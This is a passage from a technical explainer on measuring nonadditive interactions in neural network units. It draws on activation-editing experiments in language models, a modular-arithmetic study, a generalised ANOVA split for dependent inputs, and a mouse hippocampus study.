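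They measured how much the target month's score rose relative to the third-highest score among the other answers. Steering the interval worked best between layers 15 and 17. Steering with the corresponding averages for the answer worked from layer 18 onwards. Both results match the removal tests. The edits worked without scaling the vectors, whereas Feucht and colleagues had to scale theirs up tenfold. However, the two studies measured success differently.

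The average A–B interaction vectors used for steering can also be computed without the variance split. Among all prompts with a given interval, each month appears equally often as A, as B and as C, so the main effects and the other interactions average to zero. The average A–B interaction vector for that interval therefore equals the average activation minus the overall mean. Steering with these vectors is the same as difference-of-means steering, a common technique that adds the difference between two groups' average activations.

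### Borrowing an interaction from another task

The researchers then tested whether an interval between hours could replace an interval between months. They matched January to December with 1 to 12 o'clock. They then removed the A–B interaction from each months prompt and inserted the one from the corresponding hours prompt. The inserted interaction restored the accuracy lost through removal.

Keeping only the months mean and the hours interaction gave nearly the same results across layers as keeping the months interaction. Steering with vectors from the hours task also worked at similar layers. The model therefore seems to represent the interval similarly for months and hours.

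The match isn't perfect. In the Llama models, transferring the interaction from hours to months improved on the unmodified model, but transferring it from months to hours reduced accuracy.

The three-way term transferred much less reliably between tasks. Arora and colleagues suspected that different tasks store the answer along different directions in x, so they rotated one task's interaction vectors to match the other's as closely as possible. They fitted the rotation on 70% of the prompt versions and tested it on the rest. Transfer improved, especially for the three-way term. The held-out versions contained the same months or hours with different irrelevant details, so this shows that the rotation works with new details but doesn't test whether it works with new operands.

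### Why keeping less can improve accuracy

The researchers did not expect keeping only the mean and the three-way term to outperform the unmodified model. They suggest that the other interactions may interfere with the computation in the last few layers.

This is plausible because, in this task, a signal that depends only on the answer lies entirely in the three-way term, apart from its mean. By the last layers, the main effects and pairwise interactions may mostly carry information the model no longer needs, such as which months appeared in the prompt. If some of that information favours a wrong month, removing it would help.

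However, this is not a practical way to improve a model, because computing the three-way term for one prompt required knowing its three months and having the activations for all 1,728 combinations.

### Keeping five waves of a modular grid

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) ran similar tests on a complete grid of MLP neurons. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, they trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial "languages" that shared no tokens. They mainly wanted to know when the transformers would come to represent the same number in the same way in both languages.

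Some models learned only addition or only subtraction, while others learned addition together with subtraction, a second copy of addition, or finding the larger of the two numbers. For each of the five conditions, the researchers analysed 20 models that answered at least 98% of held-out problems correctly.

They recorded the activations of all 512 MLP neurons at the "=" sign for every operand pair and applied a two-dimensional Fourier transform. They selected the five frequencies with the most energy in waves that depend on a + b for addition, or on a − b for subtraction. They then ran a keep-only test and a removal test on these components.

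With only the mean and the five components kept, average accuracy was between 0.941 and 1.000, depending on the condition and task. Models trained only on addition still had perfect accuracy. Average accuracy was lowest for models that had also learned to pick the larger number. The standard deviation across those models was 0.097, so some lost considerably more accuracy than the average. The researchers did not apply this test to picking the larger number because that answer doesn't depend on a modular sum or difference.

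Removing only the five components reduced mean accuracy by between 0.987 and 0.996. For addition alone, accuracy fell to about 0.008, the level expected from guessing among 113 answers.

All the selected waves belong to the interaction, so the keep-only test discarded every neuron's main effects. In ReLU neurons that follow the earlier formula, the wave in the sum accounts for only about 11% of the variance. So a small part of a neuron's variation can be enough for the network to do the task.

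A removal test also needs a control, because removing any part of an activation might lower accuracy. In a related test, Riemenschneider and Frank estimated the eight directions that carry the answer in one language and removed them from the model's final activation vector while it worked in the other language. In models trained only on addition, accuracy fell by 0.989. Removing eight random directions, or eight answer directions from a separately trained model, lowered it by 0.001.

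The random control affected the models that had also learned to pick the larger number more, reducing their accuracy by 0.234. A moderate drop in those models would therefore not be good evidence that the removed directions carried the answer.

### From whole vectors to single units

Arora and colleagues edited all 4,096 entries of x at once, and Riemenschneider and Frank edited all 512 MLP neurons. Neither experiment shows that any single unit is conjunctive.

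The keep-only test on the modular network can give neurons a response they don't normally have. If a neuron follows the earlier formula with ReLU, its activation ranges from 0 to about 2 and is zero for half of all operand pairs. Keeping only its mean and its wave in the sum produces an activation between about 0.14 and 0.68 that depends only on a + b, unlike the original activation. The test therefore shows that later layers can use the sum wave, but it doesn't show that individual neurons respond only to the sum.

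A more direct test of a single unit would replace its activation with its additive part, m + f(a) + g(b), and leave the other units unchanged. This would remove only the interaction, whereas setting neurons to zero, as in the earlier test of the 28 addition neurons, also removes their main effects.

Testing units one at a time can be misleading. In the example with a + ab and b + ab, removing the interaction from only one unit would change the result because the interactions would no longer cancel, but removing it from both would leave the result unchanged. Researchers therefore also need to edit groups of units together.

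### States the model never produces

Editing an activation can create a state that no prompt would produce. For example, if a model's activations for the twelve months lie on a circle, their mean lies at the centre, where there are no normal activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three common ways of editing or reconstructing activations and found that all three moved activations away from their normal distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, but it can also activate pathways that the model never normally uses, so that the model gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

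Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, developed a test for whether a successful edit depends on later neurons being active outside their normal range. They restrict each later neuron to the range of activations it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on activity outside that range.

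In one test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits did so. Liu and Chen produced those edits with an optimisation procedure that they deliberately kept away from the directions that normally carry the information. Arora and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, but they calculated their edits from averages instead of searching for ones that produced the desired answer, so the risk is probably lower.

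Liu and Chen's test is less reliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Measuring how far the edited activation is from normal activations isn't a good substitute. When Liu and Chen deliberately added hidden pathways to models, edits that succeeded through those pathways in a pronoun task tended to be closer to normal activations than other successful edits were.

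## How far does the verdict depend on which operand pairs are tested?

Main effects and interaction terms are computed from averages, so they change with the range of the grid and the weight given to each pair, even though the unit's activation for each pair stays the same. An interaction share therefore describes a unit together with an input distribution (the probability weights on the operand pairs). The earlier calculations mostly weighted all pairs equally. Other weights can make a mainly additive unit look mainly interactive, or the reverse.

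### Rare and common values

Take the AND unit, whose response is ab, and let the operands be independent, each equal to 1 with probability q. Then

ab = q² + q(a − q) + q(b − q) + (a − q)(b − q)

The last piece is the interaction term, and its variance is q²(1 − q)². The unit is on with probability q², so its total variance is q²(1 − q²). Dividing the first by the second gives the interaction share:

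(1 − q) / (1 + q)

The same method gives q / (2 − q) for OR and 2q(1 − q) / (1 − 2q(1 − q)) for exclusive-or (XOR).

| Probability of a 1 | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 82% | 22% |

AND looks far more interactive than XOR when 1s are rare, but less interactive when 0s and 1s are equally common. Each unit's four-point contrast is the same in every row of the table.

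At q = 0.9, the best additive model of the AND unit predicts 0.99 when both bits are 1 and 0.09 when exactly one is, close to the true values of 1 and 0. Its only large error is when both bits are 0, where it predicts −0.81 instead of 0. That pair makes up only 1% of inputs, so the error hardly affects the share.

The one-third limit given earlier for a threshold on a sum holds only if all four pairs are equally common. If each input is on independently with probability q, the AND unit built from such a threshold has an interaction share of 82% at q = 0.1. At q = 0.01 the share is 98%, the same as for the earlier unit that fires for one pair out of 10,000.

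### A threshold inside or outside the range

The choice of range matters as much as the weights. The unit ReLU(a + b − 10) gives four different verdicts on four grids, all with equal weights:

| Operands | Behaviour on this grid | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Always off | Undefined |
| 6 to 9 | Equals a + b − 10 | 0% |
| 0 to 9 | Off for small sums, then rises | 27% |
| 0 to 99 | Off only in one corner | 0.006% |

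When both operands range from 0 to 4, their sum never exceeds 8, so the unit's output is constant and there is no variance to divide. When both range from 6 to 9, the sum is always at least 12, so ReLU changes nothing and the unit is exactly additive. The grid from 0 to 9 includes sums on both sides of the threshold. Its total variance is 3.96, and each main effect accounts for 1.452, which leaves 1.056 for the interaction.

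Extending the grid to 99 almost removes the interaction again. The unit is off for only 66 of the 10,000 pairs, and its response to the others rises as high as 188, so the bend near zero contributes almost nothing to the variance. A larger grid is therefore not always more informative. However, a single contrast can easily detect the bend. When each operand is either 0 or 10, the four responses are 0, 0, 0 and 10, so the contrast is 10 on any grid that includes those values.

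### Why the ordinary split fails for dependent operands

Operands may also depend on each other. Suppose a and b each equal 1 in half of the inputs and have a correlation of 0.8, so they match in 90% of inputs. Suppose also that a unit outputs a and ignores b.

When b is 1, a is also 1 in 90% of cases, so the weighted mean of that column is 0.9. The mean of the other column is 0.1. The ordinary formula therefore gives b a main effect of plus or minus 0.4. The unit doesn't respond to b, so the interaction term has to cancel this effect and also has a size of 0.4.

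The three variances are 0.25 for a, 0.16 for b and 0.16 for the interaction. They add up to 0.57, more than twice the unit's actual variance of 0.25. The formula gives an interaction share of 64%, even though the unit's response depends on only one operand.

Caicedo and colleagues describe this problem in general, noting that an average over the inputs that share one value also picks up the effects of any correlated inputs. One alternative is to average every row using the overall frequencies of b. But that gives weight to combinations that may never occur, and a model's response to them may be misleading. Chastaing and colleagues (2011), in *Generalized ANOVA Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, likewise say that the classical variance shares are difficult to interpret when inputs are dependent.

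### The generalised split

The usual solution keeps the four terms m, f(a), g(b) and h(a, b) but relaxes the conditions on them to hierarchical orthogonality. This requires each term to be orthogonal to every function of a smaller selection of its own operands, where orthogonality is defined by averages that use the actual weights of the pairs. Ferrere and colleagues trace the solution to a 2007 paper by Giles Hooker and to Stone's *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products in Multivariate Function Estimation* (1994), which studied approximations built from functions of only a few variables each.

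For two operands, this means that f and g average to zero, and that the weighted average of h is zero along every row and every column. It doesn't require f and g to be orthogonal to each other. The main effects then satisfy two equations:

f(a) = the weighted mean of y − m − g(b) in row a

g(b) = the weighted mean of y − m − f(a) in column b

Each main effect is thus an average taken after subtracting the other. In the example above, f(a) = a − ½ and g(b) = 0 satisfy both equations, so the split correctly attributes the unit's response to a alone. On a larger grid, one can start with g = 0 and update f and g in turn until they stop changing, or fit both at once with weighted least squares.

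As before, m + f(a) + g(b) is the best additive model of the unit, and the interaction share is one minus its R². But the variances of the main effects no longer add up neatly:

Var(y) = Var(f) + Var(g) + 2Cov(f, g) + Var(h)

For an AND unit whose operands are balanced and have correlation r, the interaction share is

(1 − r) / (3 − r)

This gives 33% for independent operands, 9% for a correlation of 0.8 and 47% for a correlation of −0.8. At 0.8, each main effect accounts for 25% of the variance, and the covariance between them accounts for another 40%. That 40% belongs to a and b jointly, and the data provide no basis for dividing it between them. It isn't an interaction, since an additive response to correlated operands has the same covariance.

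The additive model predicts 0.95 when both bits are 1 and 0.45 when they differ. The unit is off whenever the bits differ, so the second prediction is clearly wrong, but the bits differ in only 10% of inputs.

With balanced operands, XOR's interaction share stays at 100% for every correlation r strictly between −1 and 1. The unit is on with probability (1 − r)/2 whether a is 0 or 1, and the same holds for b, so neither operand has a main effect.

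### Dividing by the probability of each pair

Ferrere and colleagues give an explicit formula for the generalised split when the inputs take a finite number of values, as operands on a grid do. For two bits, the interaction term is a single pattern of signs, each divided by the probability of its pair:

| Pair | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 1/p₀₀ | −1/p₀₁ | −1/p₁₀ | 1/p₁₁ |

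A weighted average multiplies each entry by its probability, which cancels out. The weighted entries in any row or column then sum to 1 − 1 = 0, as hierarchical orthogonality requires.

The size of the interaction follows from the four-point contrast. The additive part of the response has a contrast of zero, so the interaction term must have the same contrast, C, as the response itself. Scaling the pattern to match gives

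Var(h) = C² / (1/p₀₀ + 1/p₀₁ + 1/p₁₀ + 1/p₁₁)

This expression covers both the frequency and the correlation examples. The numerator depends only on the unit, and the denominator depends only on the input distribution. A rare pair makes the denominator large, so the interaction's variance can't be much larger than C² times the probability of the rarest pair.

For larger grids, the formula uses similar patterns for each row and column value, and their sizes come from solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per cell. Ferrere and colleagues say that standard computers can solve this system exactly for up to about 10,000 cells, which is just enough for a 100 by 100 grid. With only two operands, a shortcut is to fit the additive model, which has 199 free parameters on a grid of that size, and take the remainder as the interaction.

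### Pairs that never occur

The decomposition is unique if every pair has a nonzero probability. As the probability of one pair approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and Var(h) falls to zero, whatever the contrast. Var(h) can therefore be close to zero even when the unit still has an interaction that depends on that pair.

Ferrere and colleagues consider two bits that are never both 1. Only three pairs remain, and a constant plus a main effect of each bit can fit any three values exactly. Combinations that include an interaction would fit equally well, but the researchers choose the version without one because it is the simplest. This convention is sensible, but it provides no evidence that the unit is additive. On those three pairs, a unit that adds the bits, an OR unit and an XOR unit all respond with 0, 1 and 1. They differ only on the missing pair, where they respond with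 2, 1 and 0 respectively.

In the extreme case, every tested pair has b = a, and the grid contains only its diagonal. Every response is then a function of a single number, so an additive model fits perfectly and the interaction share is zero for any unit that varies. The fit doesn't show which operand matters, because assigning the whole response to a, assigning it all to b, or dividing it between them gives the same predictions for the tested pairs.

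In one of Ferrere and colleagues' tests, the function had three inputs, two of which were always equal. Their algorithm considers inputs in a fixed order and skips any that add nothing new, so it credited the first of the identical inputs and ignored the other. If the order had been reversed, it would have credited the other input instead. They stress that this ambiguity comes from the data and would affect any method of this kind.

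A good additive fit may cover only a tiny fraction of the possible input combinations. One test used a dataset that describes 8,124 mushrooms by 22 features, which could in principle form about 10¹⁴ combinations. Main effects alone reproduced a classifier's output almost perfectly on those mushrooms, but combinations outside the dataset could still reveal interactions.

Missing pairs cause a milder problem in language-model grids. In the subtraction prompts of Nikankin and colleagues, b was never larger than a. If all the remaining pairs in such a triangle have equal weight, this constraint alone gives the operands a correlation of 0.5. On a triangle with operands from 0 to 99, the column for b includes only values of a from b to 99, so a unit that outputs a has a column mean of (b + 99)/2. Under the ordinary formula, its response would appear to rise by half a point for each step in b, even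 though the unit ignores b.

The generalised split works well on the triangle because there are 5,050 pairs and the additive model has only 199 free parameters, but it still can't describe the missing half of the grid. Likewise, Baeumel and colleagues used additions without carries, so a neuron that fires only when two digits sum to 10 or more would never have fired in their experiment.

### Months that coincide

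A few special pairs can also have a disproportionate effect on the verdict. For their months task, Arora and colleagues measured the average length of the A–B interaction vectors for each interval between A and B, using one version of the prompt at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. The average was 7.4 when A and B were the same month. For the other intervals, it ranged from 2.3 for months seven apart to 5.9 for consecutive months.

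The contrast was sharper for the two interactions that the model didn't seem to need. The average length for B and C was 4.3 when the months coincided and between 0.9 and 1.9 otherwise. For C and A, it was 6.4 when the months coincided and between 1.2 and 3.2 otherwise.

Only one in twelve pairs uses the same month twice. If all vectors with the same interval had the same length, these pairs would contribute about 30% of the squared size of the A–B interaction and more than half for each of the other two. An energy fraction that includes them would therefore partly measure how the model responds to a repeated month.

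Coincident months (A = B) also affect the mode fraction, which measures how well the difference between two months accounts for the interaction. A unit that is on when A = B and off for all other pairs has a mode fraction of 1 because its response depends only on the difference, but it can't distinguish an interval of two months from an interval of five. Arora and colleagues report that including coincident months inflates the mode fraction in their data.

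They dealt with this by splitting the activations for all 1,728 prompts and then setting the interaction vectors to zero wherever two of the three months coincided, which leaves 1,320 prompts. Splitting first keeps the months independent because the grid is full, but it also lets the coincident prompts influence the averages. For the unit that is on only when A = B, the mean of every row and column is 1/12, so the interaction term is 11/12 on the diagonal and −1/12 everywhere else. Setting the diagonal to zero still leaves −1/12 in the other 132 cells, even though the unit is off in all of them.

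Giving the diagonal zero weight and recomputing the split avoids this, because the unit is constant on the remaining pairs and so has no interaction there. The operands are dependent over those pairs, so the recomputation must use the generalised version of the split. Arora and colleagues instead repeated most of their analyses with the coincident months included. The pairwise interactions still became organised before the three-way interaction, so the exclusion doesn't seem to determine their main conclusion.

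### Variables that change together in a moving animal

A researcher can usually test every operand pair in a network, but a freely moving animal chooses its own combinations. A running mouse is also moving fast, and a mouse touching an object is necessarily at the object's location, so a neuron that responds to one such variable will also appear to respond to the other.

Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, looked for this effect in the hippocampus of 16 mice exploring an arena over 64 sessions. They tested each neuron against 17 variables, including position, speed, direction, rearing and contact with objects. A neuron counted as selective for a variable if the two shared enough mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They then tried to remove selectivities due to correlated behaviour. In their discussion, they attribute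 about 40% of apparent mixed selectivity to such correlations.

After the correction, the number of neurons selective for two or more variables fell from 1,480 to 868, a drop of 41.4%, with each neuron counted once per session. The original 1,480 were 19.0% of the neurons selective for at least one variable.

Most of the drop came from rules the researchers had set in advance. Some variables overlap by definition. For example, freezing is a form of rest, and the researchers defined running by speed. If a neuron was selective for both variables in such a pair, they kept one and discarded the other. They also merged position with a zone of the arena if the neuron's preferred location lay in that zone, and discarded the zone otherwise.

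Only 260 pairs of related variables were left for a statistical test of whether selectivity for each variable persisted once the other was known. Both selectivities persisted in 92.7% of these pairs. The 40% figure therefore mostly reflects overlap in the original list of variables, and is much weaker evidence that separate but correlated variables often create false mixed selectivity.

The figure also provides little evidence about interactions in the sense used for operand grids. A neuron that adds a response to position and a response to direction has mutual information with both, so it would count as mixed before and after the correction. The method therefore can't measure how many of the 868 neurons have a nonadditive response. Some of the 868 may not even be mixed. In simulations, 4.5% of neurons with a single true selectivity were still classified as having two or more after the correction,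 compared with 11.2% of the selective neurons in the recordings.

Pospelov and colleagues note that if objects stay in fixed places, responses to an object can't be clearly separated from responses to its location. Moving the objects solves this by adding the missing combinations of object and location. The same problem arises when every tested pair has b = a.

### Uniform or natural weights?

A uniform grid is better for finding out what a unit can compute because it weights every pair equally. This keeps the operands independent and gives rare combinations enough weight to show up in the interaction share. Researchers who use the same range can also compare shares across units or models.

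Some of the tested pairs may hardly ever occur outside the experiment. A network's response to them may be a side effect of what it learned from other inputs. A large interaction share could then come mostly from pairs that have little influence on the network's training or ordinary behaviour.

Natural weights match how often each operand pair occurs in the network's training or use. They are better for finding out what a unit usually does, such as whether an additive model would predict its activation well on typical inputs. Ferrere and colleagues add that a model learns only from its training data, not from the true distribution of its inputs, and they use the distribution of the data to explain the model. But natural weights are hard to define for a language model. Numbers appear in prices, dates and tables as well as in sums, and the frequencies may differ between these uses.

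Natural weights can also hide the interaction a researcher is looking for. With a correlation of 0.8, the AND unit has an interaction share of only 9%, yet the additive model is badly wrong whenever the operands differ. If those inputs are rare but important, the low share is misleading.

For claims about mechanism, the uniform grid should therefore come first, followed by a second calculation that weights the pairs by their natural frequency. Once the full grid is available, one can recompute the split for any distribution over it without running the network again, because the activations don't depend on how the pairs are weighted. The documentation of *functionalANOVA* (2019), a software routine for the generalised split, describes a similar approach, in which the user estimates the input distribution from data and uses it to weight the points of a grid. Starting with a sample drawn at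 natural frequencies works less well, because it may contain no examples of the rarest pairs.

If the uniform share is high and the natural share is low, the unit's interaction lies mostly in rare operand pairs, or its main effects are much larger on common inputs.

### What to state with an interaction share

A reader can't interpret an interaction share without knowing the range of each operand and how the pairs are weighted. In the simplest case, "Operands from 0 to 99, all pairs equally weighted" is enough. For a threshold unit, it also helps to give the shares for a few smaller ranges, since the interaction share for ReLU(a + b − 10) fell from 27% to almost nothing when the range grew.

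The report should list any excluded pairs and give the reason, such as the number of tokens, a negative answer or two identical operands. It should also state whether the exclusion came before or after the split. If it came before, the ordinary row and column means are no longer valid in general, and the researcher should use the generalised version.

The input distribution also includes the wording of the prompt. For the months task in Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues drew ten versions of the prompt from the 21,728 that can be made by combining 194 names, four words for the event and 28 dates. Reporting both the pool and the sample size lets readers judge which variations the results cover.

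Researchers should also publish some of the raw four-point contrasts, which don't depend on the weights. For a 100 by 100 grid, the 9,801 contrasts that share one reference row and one reference column are enough, because they determine all the others. Dividing each contrast by the difference between the unit's highest and lowest activation makes units with different scales comparable. The average contrast does depend on the weights, so showing the distribution of contrasts or publishing the grid itself is better.
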